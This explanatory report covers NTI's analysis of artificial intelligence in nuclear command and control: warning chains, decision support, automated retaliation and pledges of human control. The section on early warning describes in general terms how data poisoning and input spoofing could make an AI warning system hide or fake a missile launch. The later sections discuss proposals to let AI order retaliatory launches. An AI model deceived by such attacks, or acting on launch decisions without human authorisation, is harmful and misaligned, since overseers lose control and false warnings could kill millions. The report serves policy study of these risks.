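# The Nuclear Threat Initiative on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

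## NTI and the path from a missile warning to a nuclear decision

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington that works to reduce the dangers of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and emerging technologies. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, and Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, launched it in 2001. Christine Wormuth, who was Secretary of the Army from 2021 to 2025, became its president and chief executive on 17 November 2025, and the board has since elected Ray Rothrock, a business and technology leader, to succeed Nunn as chair. NTI (2025) describes itself as nonpartisan. Many of its leading figures come from the institutions it hopes to influence, and it has since announced that a sitting US senator, Todd Young, is joining its board. NTI publishes studies, advises officials and brings governments and experts together, but it has no authority over any country's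 arsenal and its recommendations are not binding.

Since about 2020, NTI has studied how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the people, sensors, procedures and links that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders to nuclear forces. In the United States it includes more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Much of this equipment dates from the Cold War and the United States is now replacing it, so engineers and officers have to decide how much AI to build into the new version. The harm a software error could do depends greatly on where it occurs in the chain from detecting an attack to transmitting orders.

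### The American warning chain

Infrared satellites normally give the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of a missile's exhaust. Their signal sets off an alert in Colorado at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters. According to NTI's main paper on AI in nuclear command and control, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), analysts there work to confirm that the satellite has detected a real launch and that ground-based radar has picked it up too. They also check the missile's calculated path and likely target. They quickly send the information to military and political leaders if they believe the threat is real, but not if they judge it an error.

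Machines already do much of this work. The large early-warning radars have to track many objects at once, tell one type from another, and calculate where each came from and where it will land. Hruby and Miller call the operation semi-automatic, with trained crews as a final check.

The next stage is a series of conferences over secure lines. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes them in an imagined Russian first strike. The first conference assesses the warning data. If the evidence of a launch strengthens, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The calls link the president with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces. Participants follow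 a script, partly for speed and partly to keep an accurate record of decisions.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans and communications equipment. To give an order, the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card and chooses either a prepared plan or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis.

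The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. One is very-low-frequency radio, which can penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive the message without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to launch a weapon. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in flight, so every chance to catch a mistake comes before launch.

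### Why one sensor is not enough

The US system uses two kinds of instrument to detect an attack because they are prone to different errors. Reflected sunlight, for instance, might register on an infrared satellite as a missile plume, but it would not produce a radar track. Pentagon guidance that Hays cites calls for "two independent information sources using different physical principles", an approach specialists know as dual phenomenology.

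In 1979 a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another. US nuclear forces went on higher alert both times. Both faults were in the computers that handled the warning, not in the satellites or radars. Independent sensors help with this kind of fault too, because officers can check whether those sensors have detected anything. The 1979 alarm led to a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference.

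Public accounts differ slightly on how strict the rule is. According to Saltini and colleagues, the system alerts the command centres only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays says satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Both can be true if confirmation from a second sensor is required to act on a warning but not to pass it on early. The second check takes time because a radar cannot detect the missile until it comes into view.

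### Decision time and the pressure to fire first

Decision time is the time a leader has between a credible warning and the moment he or she must choose. It is shorter than the missile's flight time because detection, checking and conferring use up some of those minutes. Hays estimates that an intercontinental attack would give as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and some missiles launched from submarines or from within the region only minutes. Hruby and Miller put the decision time for an ICBM attack at about 15 minutes.

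Leaders have a deadline for deciding whether to retaliate because some of the weapons they would use may not survive the attack. Land-based missiles in silos sit at known locations, so a leader who waits for explosions to confirm the attack may lose them. But firing on a false warning would start a nuclear war. Launch under attack means firing after warning of an incoming strike but before it destroys the weapons. Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. He adds a third option, riding out the whole strike before responding. The United States deliberately does not say which it would do.

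The pressure eases if a country has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. These are usually submarines at sea, though several states also rely on missiles on mobile launchers. When rivals are confident in such forces, none of them gains much by striking first. This supports strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Stability depends on what each side believes about the other as well as on hardware. A better sensor may give one country more time to think, but it may also convince a rival that the rival's hidden missiles can now be found.

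### Russian and Chinese practice as of 2021

Hruby and Miller also describe what they could learn about the other two large nuclear powers. Their account dates from August 2021, and they warn that much of it is based on limited public information.

Hruby and Miller report that Russia's detection system automatically warns the leadership as soon as it records a launch. A duty officer separately reports that the warning has gone out, and can argue for blocking it from going further if he or she suspects an error. In the American system, by contrast, people at NORAD have to believe a warning before it goes to the leadership. Russia also has Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet-era retaliation system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. According to Hruby and Miller, it is widely believed but not confirmed that a person must authorise Perimeter before it launches anything.

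China relied entirely on ground-based sensors at the time. Russia had announced in 2019 that it was helping China build an early-warning system, which outside experts thought would include satellites. China had not disclosed how a warning would reach its leaders or published a policy on human supervision of AI in nuclear weapons. Hruby and Miller found the lack of a policy concerning. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control three years later.

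### People, rules and learning machines

Hruby and Miller distinguish three relationships between a person and an automated system. With a human in the loop, a person makes the final decision. With a human on the loop, the system can act while a person supervises it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human involvement.

A country can have different arrangements at different links of the chain. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, argued before Congress for moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in nuclear missile detection, to take advantage of the speed of machines. The president would still have decided whether to launch, but would have acted on a warning that machines produced under human supervision.

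A person in the loop helps only if they are able and willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output even against one's own evidence or judgement. Hruby and Miller also note the opposite fault, a "trust gap", in which people new to a system ignore good advice because it goes against their experience. Some research suggests that the trust gap gives way to automation bias over time. That would be a problem for a warning system, whose operators might watch it perform well for years before it gives a false alarm. Hays cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of what can happen when automation speeds up a decision and leaves little time to deliberate.

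The kind of software also matters, because people use "AI" for both rules-based software and machine learning. Saying that a nuclear system "uses AI" is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which. Rules-based software follows "if–then" instructions that people have written, so its behaviour is predictable, but it can fail when something happens that no rule covers. Machine learning finds patterns in large sets of examples and gives probabilistic answers. It can cope with more varied conditions, but it can fail badly on cases unlike its training data, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular result.

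### What is known about AI in NC3 today

The warning network has used automation from the start. American air-defence computers processed radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellites used automated recognition to distinguish missile plumes from the background.

The fullest public inventory of current AI use in nuclear command and control is *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California. It describes narrow tools in supporting roles, such as monitoring, translation, training operators and predicting when equipment will fail. Mishra and Reiner write that missile early warning relies on rules-based software to identify a launch and its path, and that people then validate the result. Their main example of a newer system is NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data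 from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data previously stayed in separate systems.

Saltini and colleagues also list software that shows commanders their options and the consequences of each, and programs that can quickly compose an authenticated launch message once a person has decided to launch. None of these tools makes the launch decision, but all of them affect how fast the people around the president work, and several affect what those people see.

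The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy referred to new technology for "information display and data analysis" but did not mention AI by name. In its 2025 statement to Congress, Strategic Command said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. "Informing" seems broad enough to cover the warning chain as well as the launch order, but the statement does not list which actions count as critical. Hays, writing in January 2026, found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

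Much of the rest is classified, including the Pentagon's rules for certifying a system as fit for nuclear command, so outsiders cannot tell what standards a machine-learning tool would have to meet before being used there. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred some uses of AI from hints in public documents. For example, they expect a naval data link to include AI, although its manufacturer does not mention any.

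They also think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into NC3. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI has supplied models to the three US nuclear weapons laboratories for research, and that Anthropic has worked with the government to evaluate its own model's performance and risks in the nuclear domain. This seems a weak basis for the claim, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the warning chain. The evidence shows that advanced models are in use in the nuclear weapons establishment, but not whether any of them helps assess a possible attack.

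AI could also influence nuclear decisions without being installed in a nuclear system. Many of the satellites and communication links in NC3 also serve ordinary military operations. In 2020 General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, said that NC3 and the new command network for conventional forces would have to inform each other, and experts widely expect that network to use AI. This kind of influence is the main concern of Shanahan (2026), a retired lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, he argues that the most consequential risks may come less from giving AI authority over weapons than from letting it shape what commanders believe to be true. If he is right, checking only the launch order would be too late to catch the problem.

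### NTI's work on the subject

NTI's work on AI grew out of its work on computer security. In *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, published in 2018, its study group on cyber threats warned that an attack on a warning system could make it falsely report a nuclear strike. In a November 2020 report on digital modernisation, NTI found that most of the planned US nuclear programmes would introduce new digital components. Hruby and Miller's August 2021 paper addressed AI directly and assessed its risks separately for each function of NC3. NTI's FutureSafe programme took up human control in 2025, and the latest publication in this work is an essay from September 2026.

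## How AI could change warning, advice and launch

Hruby and Miller divide nuclear command and control into four functions that AI might take on: keeping communications working, detecting an attack, advising leaders, and launching in retaliation. Most of the uses they describe are hypothetical, because in 2021 they found little public evidence of real ones. They looked ahead ten years at most. For each function, they considered what AI would add, how it could fail, and how it would affect strategic stability. Their conclusions range from cautious support for AI in communications to firm rejection of automated launch.

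### Communications

AI could defend the network against hackers. Other networks have used automated defences, such as spam filters and antivirus engines, since at least 2005. A nuclear network could run several detection algorithms at once and look for patterns that help identify the attacker. AI could also reroute messages. Commanders now rely on spare links in space, in the air and on the ground. Software that monitored every link could choose the best path at each moment and set up a new one if an attack cut the usual route.

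The defensive software would be a new target. An intruder could tamper with the algorithm or its input data, for instance to hide a missile launch. A third party could insert fake images of an incoming attack. Operators might not notice, because it is hard to see how a machine-learning system reaches its results. Hruby and Miller therefore advise militaries to find these weaknesses in less dangerous systems before using such software in NC3.

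They still consider this the most beneficial and least risky use of AI, and probably a stabilising one. An adversary that doubts its hackers can succeed has less reason to rely on them. Rerouting could also prevent escalation. US and Russian doctrine at the time allowed a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure, and a country whose network recovers quickly has less reason to respond that way. But the effect could be destabilising if only one state had such defences, or if one state learned to break through everyone else's.

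### Early warning with existing sensors

The simplest use of AI in early warning would be to speed up analysis at satellite and radar stations before the data reaches NORAD. At NORAD, AI could combine the satellite and radar data with other intelligence. It could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches from the same place and help distinguish missiles from decoys or natural phenomena. It might also detect a failing sensor before it caused a false alarm.

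The US military is working on tools of this kind. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Neither project shows that AI now validates nuclear warnings.

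A major difficulty is the shortage of training data. Engineers have recordings of ballistic missile launches, but for newer missiles they would have to add synthetic data, which they could generate from physical models of how the rocket burns. There is also very little data on warning systems failing, and none on a large nuclear attack. Synthetic data contains only what its designers thought to include, so a model could do well in every test and still fail in a situation nobody anticipated.

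An adversary could also cause errors deliberately. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts misleading examples into the training data, and the damage may stay hidden until the model makes a mistake. In spoofing, the attacker alters a trained model's input. Researchers have shown that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a model misclassify it. An attacker might use either method to hide a launch or fake one.

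Some errors could occur without an attacker. In 1979, a training tape caused a false alarm at NORAD. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI assessing all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Recognising the mistake required someone to look beyond that data. Lin's argument seems right for a model that gets its data from the computer running the tape, but not necessarily for one with separate links to the satellites and radars. The risk therefore depends on how engineers connect the system as well as on how well it recognises missiles.

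In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American strike, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass it on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, worry that the next officer in Petrov's position may simply trust the machine. Hruby and Miller warn that even a sceptical officer may have no time to reach an independent judgement. They wanted AI warning systems to be understandable and continuously tested, but wrote that neither such systems nor the methods for testing them yet existed. Agahi adds that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a threat.

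Despite all this, Hruby and Miller conclude that adding AI to today's satellites and radars would probably be stabilising if states manage the risks, because leaders would have a fuller picture and possibly more time.

### When faster analysis gives a leader more time

Hruby and Miller put decision time in an ICBM attack at about 15 minutes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI shortens the assessment by three minutes while the leader's deadline for acting stays the same.

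| Situation | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|
| Assessment takes as long as it does now | 15 |
| AI saves 3 minutes and officers accept its result | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| AI saves 3 minutes, but officers spend 3 more checking its result | 15 + 3 − 3 = 15 |
| AI saves 3 minutes, but officers spend 5 more checking its result | 15 + 3 − 5 = 13 |
| AI saves 3 minutes, but a rival deploys missiles that arrive 3 minutes sooner | 15 + 3 − 3 = 15 |

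If the early result comes from satellites alone and the radars confirm it no sooner than before, the leader still has confirmed information for only 15 of the 18 minutes. Hruby and Miller suggest an alert could go out before confirmation if a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts have already seen preparations. Leaders could start conferring, then change course if the radars found nothing. That would give them the most time but also bring more unconfirmed warnings to the president.

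Faster warning may not be the best way to gain time. In an endnote, Hruby and Miller cite a 2019 report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government. In it, Chambers and colleagues concluded that faster warning would probably cost more and achieve less than other measures, such as preparing senior advisers well and ensuring that nuclear forces can survive an attack.

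### Hypersonic missiles

A hypersonic glide vehicle can travel as fast as a ballistic missile, but it flies through the upper atmosphere, so ground-based radar detects it later. It can also manoeuvre, which makes its target hard to predict. Hruby and Miller describe an AI system that would track the vehicle from space, compare its movements with the known abilities of different missiles, and match its possible routes to likely targets.

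Such a system would predict the target more accurately the longer it tracked the missile, but each extra minute would leave the leader one minute less to decide. In the example above, a system that tracked for three more minutes to narrow down the targets would use up all the time it had saved. Hruby and Miller say only that the balance needs careful thought. The right balance probably depends on what the leader needs to know. An early, rough prediction may be enough to start a conference, but not to tell whether the missile is heading for a silo or a city.

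Training would be difficult here too, because there have been few flight tests and synthetic data is a poor substitute for them. The system would also need more satellites. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era warning constellation and is preparing to field a new design. Hruby and Miller expected larger sensor networks to lead to the use of AI, because people could not process so much data in time.

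### How better sensors could threaten second-strike forces

Hruby and Miller are much less confident about stability when states combine AI with new sensors. One reason is that tracking a missile also helps to shoot it down. Russia says it wants nuclear hypersonic missiles to evade US missile defences. The United States could see better satellite tracking as a way to recover lost warning time, but Russia could see the satellites as part of a system for intercepting its missiles, and might then look for other ways to get through. Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, has made this concern more pressing. Senior US military leaders see a key role for AI in the shield's command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

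The other reason concerns mobile missiles. A country with a small arsenal can protect its missiles by moving them on trucks so that an enemy cannot find them all. AI that searched satellite images for these trucks, or for signs that crews were preparing a launch, would give the searching country earlier notice of an attack and more time to think. It would also make the missiles' owner fear losing them in a first strike. The owner might then build more missiles, plan to use them first, or adopt launch on warning (also called launch under attack), which would leave it with less time to think and a risk of acting on a false alarm.

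In 2021 this was a particular concern for China and North Korea, which relied on mobile missiles for their second-strike capability. Russia also had many mobile missiles, but it had others in silos and on submarines. Lin similarly argues that a disarming first strike would become more tempting if AI and advanced sensors could locate submarines. Hruby and Miller thought locating them this way was conceivable but saw many technical obstacles.

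Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, a US research organisation, point out that AI-aided tracking can be destabilising if a rival merely believes that it works. States can also respond with camouflage designed to fool AI. Hruby and Miller wondered in 2021 whether China and North Korea were already expanding their arsenals because they feared such tracking. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a projection that China may go from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. That growth is consistent with the theory, but China could have many other reasons for it. Hruby and Miller conclude that the ability to find mobile missiles would be destabilising, and that combining it with better missile tracking could be seriously destabilising.

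### Decision support

After a warning, AI could help leaders understand the situation and choose a response by sorting through reports, drone video and satellite images, pointing out anything unusual, and suggesting what might happen next. Hruby and Miller imagine a system showing leaders that no massive attack is under way even though panic is spreading on social media.

AI could also compare responses, although ordinary software can already calculate blast and radiation effects using current weather and population data. AI might add a simulation in which it plays both sides of a conflict and predicts the next few moves. Hruby and Miller say this depends on whether this kind of training is possible and gives reliable results. There is no record of nuclear exchanges to check the results against.

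Hruby and Miller identify several ways AI advice could mislead. A mistake in a conventional command network could spread to the nuclear one, an algorithm could treat unrelated events as a single coordinated attack, and designers could build their misunderstandings of an adversary into the rules or data. Even so, Hruby and Miller rate decision support as relatively low risk and probably stabilising, provided that states introduce it carefully and train people to avoid automation bias.

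Lin gives reasons to doubt that rating. In Lin's view, AI is safer when people have time to review its output and can check it against known facts. Advice on how to respond during an attack may meet neither condition. Lin also imagines a fully automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation, which the leader then accepts or rejects. A human is still in the loop, but knows only what the AI has supplied. Hruby and Miller give the same rating to tools that recommend a response and tools that organise reports. Lin's objection is strong for the first kind but weaker for the second, because staff can check the original reports.

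Conventional forces already use AI in this way. Agahi reports that the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and that this greatly shortened the targeting process. Agahi cites the war as evidence that it is dangerous to rely on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them.

### Automated retaliatory launch

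The only known precedent is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1986 so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that once someone activated it, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If not, it automatically transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. In Hruby and Miller's account, the final step was left to those officers, who could launch rockets that transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

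Recent descriptions call Perimeter a backup to Russia's main command system. Media claims that it now uses AI are unconfirmed. Its simple rules could still go wrong. Hruby and Miller cite Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher, who suggests that Perimeter could mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack, or launch because terrorists had cut its communication lines.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in deterrence, want the United States to consider going further. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argue that new weapons leave presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might arrive only six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command network before anyone detected them. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select one of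 the approved responses and order it. Perimeter waits for explosions and a loss of contact, whereas this system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons.

The proposal also draws on deterrence theory. An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on security policy, describes the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that responds automatically. An enemy that knows retaliation is automatic has less reason to test whether the other side is willing to retaliate.

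Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI is "no panacea" and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repeated practice, as it can learn a board game. They also list alternatives: forces that can survive a first strike, a policy of attacking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, and missiles placed close enough to rivals to push them into arms control. They returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody had seriously proposed entrusting the launch decision to a computer. This seems to conflict with Lowther and McGiffin's plan, in which the president would set the conditions but the machine would decide whether an attack had met them.

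Hruby and Miller reply that a failure here could itself be a nuclear attack. They find it hard to see why a nuclear war "would be better fought at machine speed", especially since the main purpose of nuclear weapons is deterrence. Requiring human approval would not remove the danger, because the person might trust the machine too readily and simulated training data might hide faults. They also describe "decide under attack", an alternative from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral. While missiles were in flight, the president would say what should happen if they exploded and the president died. Forces would respond only after confirming several nuclear explosions and waiting some hours.

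Winnefeld's plan works only if enough weapons and communications survive the attack, and the case for automation depends mainly on whether they would. If enough would survive, the United States can wait for certainty. Otherwise, the time pressure that Lowther and McGiffin describe is real, but protecting the forces would relieve it without giving a machine control over launch.

A state might also automate its weapons to support aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. That would not stop a computer, so Schwartz and Horowitz warned in August 2026 that a leader could make such threats more effective by handing control to one. They tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes if NATO attacks its forces there. Some respondents read that Putin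 would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others read that an automated system would.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz report mixed results. Among 800 members of the British public, automation raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points, and the share strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second public survey of about 1,060 people, with less stark wording, again found that automation made the threat more believable, but it had no statistically significant effect on willingness to back down. In a third survey, 117 British Members of Parliament were about nine points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated, but they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when the threat was automated, the MPs may have been less certain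 of their estimate or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

The scenario also removed a major source of doubt by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. The surveys are therefore better evidence that an aggressor could be tempted to automate than that automating would work, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend it.

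### The ranking and its 2021 assumptions

Hruby and Miller also consider autonomous delivery vehicles, which could change course and find targets without human control. They accept that these might strengthen second-strike forces by evading defences, but recommend banning fully autonomous ones because they would be unpredictable and vulnerable to hacking.

Hruby and Miller sum up their views in a chart that plots the benefit of each use against its risk and uses colour to show its effect on stability. Among the NC3 functions, communications comes out best and automated launch worst, with decision support and early warning in between. These positions are expert judgement, and Hruby and Miller did not measure failure rates or test any systems. The chart also gives early warning a single position, although their analysis reaches quite different conclusions about existing sensors and new ones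 that can find mobile missiles.

Several of Hruby and Miller's assumptions about AI no longer hold. In 2021 they wrote that fully autonomous AI systems were rare, and that more general AI was probably a decade or two away. They also reported that experts did not think attackers were yet successfully using AI to learn and improve their methods. General-purpose models now carry out long tasks on their own and can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended networks. These advances have helped attackers as well as defenders, which casts most doubt on the favourable rating for communications. Hruby and Miller also cited a prediction that AI in nuclear systems would be rules-based. That still broadly describes how the United States identifies a missile launch, but Northrop Grumman's work shows that machine learning is moving closer to the warning chain.

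Other parts of the analysis have held up better. The lack of real data on nuclear attacks is still a problem for training, even with more capable models. The danger to mobile missiles grows as AI improves, because better AI is more likely to find them.

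## Pledges of human control and what they leave open

After rejecting automated launch, Hruby and Miller urged nuclear-armed states to declare how far they would let machines control their weapons. They thought the declarations could be quite simple and offered three examples:

- Humans will always authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- The state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems.
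- AI that advises leaders within NC3 will always offer non-nuclear responses as well as nuclear ones.

The declaration on advice would restrict both who decides and what software shows a leader. If software gives a president only a list of nuclear strikes, the president still makes the final choice, but the list omits waiting, negotiating or using conventional weapons. The main pledges since 2021 have covered human control but not the options a machine presents.

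### The American commitment of 2022

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop". Strategic Command repeated that pledge to Congress in 2025. The pledge also covers actions critical to informing the president, so a fully automated warning chain would probably break it even if only the president could order a launch. Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022.

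Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, the first report from NTI's FutureSafe programme, trace the American pledge to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and NTI does not take credit for it. In March 2021, five months before Hruby and Miller's paper came out, the commission advised Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Hruby had joined the Department of Energy as under secretary for nuclear security by the time the Pentagon published its review, but that is not evidence that she or NTI shaped the pledge's wording.

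### Biden and Xi in Lima

In 2021 Hruby and Miller found no published Chinese policy on human supervision of AI in nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before, according to a White House transcript. China's account of the meeting also included the point.

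A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a conference text in Seoul that dealt with AI and nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan left that question for Beijing to answer and said only that the two governments now had this agreement, which they had not had at their summit in Woodside, California, a year earlier. China may have changed its policy, or it may have been willing to tell Washington something it would not sign in a larger group.

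The affirmation does not define "human control". Supporters of Lowther and McGiffin's American "dead hand" could say that it meets the standard because the president would have set the conditions for launch in advance. Critics could reply that no person would decide at the time of launch.

The affirmation is also narrower than the American pledge, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin's fully automated chain from sensors to recommendation would comply with it as long as a person gave the final approval.

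Neither government agreed to let the other verify compliance, and verification would be difficult anyway. The satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether an officer has questioned a warning before passing it on. A government could also change its software after an inspection. One expert told Shaw and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a fact without revealing the details behind it, could show a rival that a whole arsenal is operating within agreed limits. This might work for the location or alert status of weapons, but it is harder to see how it could prove that a person had exercised independent judgement.

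The affirmation involved only two of the nine nuclear-armed states and depended on the next US administration to carry it forward. Sullivan said, when asked, that Donald Trump's incoming team had given no assurances. A year later, Shaw and colleagues discussed the American pledge but not the one in Lima, and they did not suggest that NTI helped to bring it about.

### Russia and the United Nations

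Russia had made no comparable public pledge by late 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The non-binding resolution called for human control over such systems. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against. Since the United States had already made its own pledge, a vote against the resolution is not proof that a government wants machines to launch its weapons.

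The leaders of the United States, China and Russia discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine at their first three-way talks on 19 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Such talks could be a place to seek a Russian commitment on AI.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, which includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House's passage on AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical to the Chinese one but uses Trump's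 preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI).

Neither passage on AI mentions nuclear weapons, and the only nuclear item in the Chinese list concerns Iran. The passages also don't define an AI incident, so it is unclear whether a false alarm in a military warning system would count as one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

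Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope of the agreement is uncertain because Bessent first spoke of "any" military decisions, but then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The understanding presumably covers a nuclear launch, which would surely be a major military action, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons.

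The Chinese account is more general. According to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's call to both countries, whereas Bessent described an agreement.

| Statement | Role for people | What it covers |
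|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human "in the loop" | All actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Shenzhen, Bessent's account | Humans "involved" | Military decisions, or perhaps only major military actions |
| Shenzhen, Xi's remarks | Human control | AI in general |

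The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action than the Lima affirmation, but it requires less of the people concerned. An officer who watches a screen while a machine selects targets is involved in the operation, but may not control it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two sides may find it hard to agree on detailed rules. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

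### Did the Lima pledge cost anything?

Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. This partly concedes the objection that Biden and Xi gave up nothing in Lima, because no leader would willingly do so. Sullivan described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He defended the affirmation as a basic principle on which the two governments could build.

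There is some reason to doubt the sceptic's premise. Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to consider automating its response, and Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that an aggressor could make a nuclear threat more believable by automating it. A leader who had publicly promised human control would have to break that promise to make such a threat, which would do the leader some political harm, though perhaps only a little.

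There is weaker evidence that the pledge has become a basis for further agreements. The two governments now have an AI dialogue and plans for better crisis communication, which could help in a nuclear emergency. But they have not publicly defined human control over nuclear use or agreed on a way to verify it. Trade and general worries about AI could also have led to the 2026 talks without the Lima affirmation.

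### Why NTI considers a human in the loop insufficient

Shaw and colleagues argue that even a state that keeps its promise could start a nuclear war by mistake. They say keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy.

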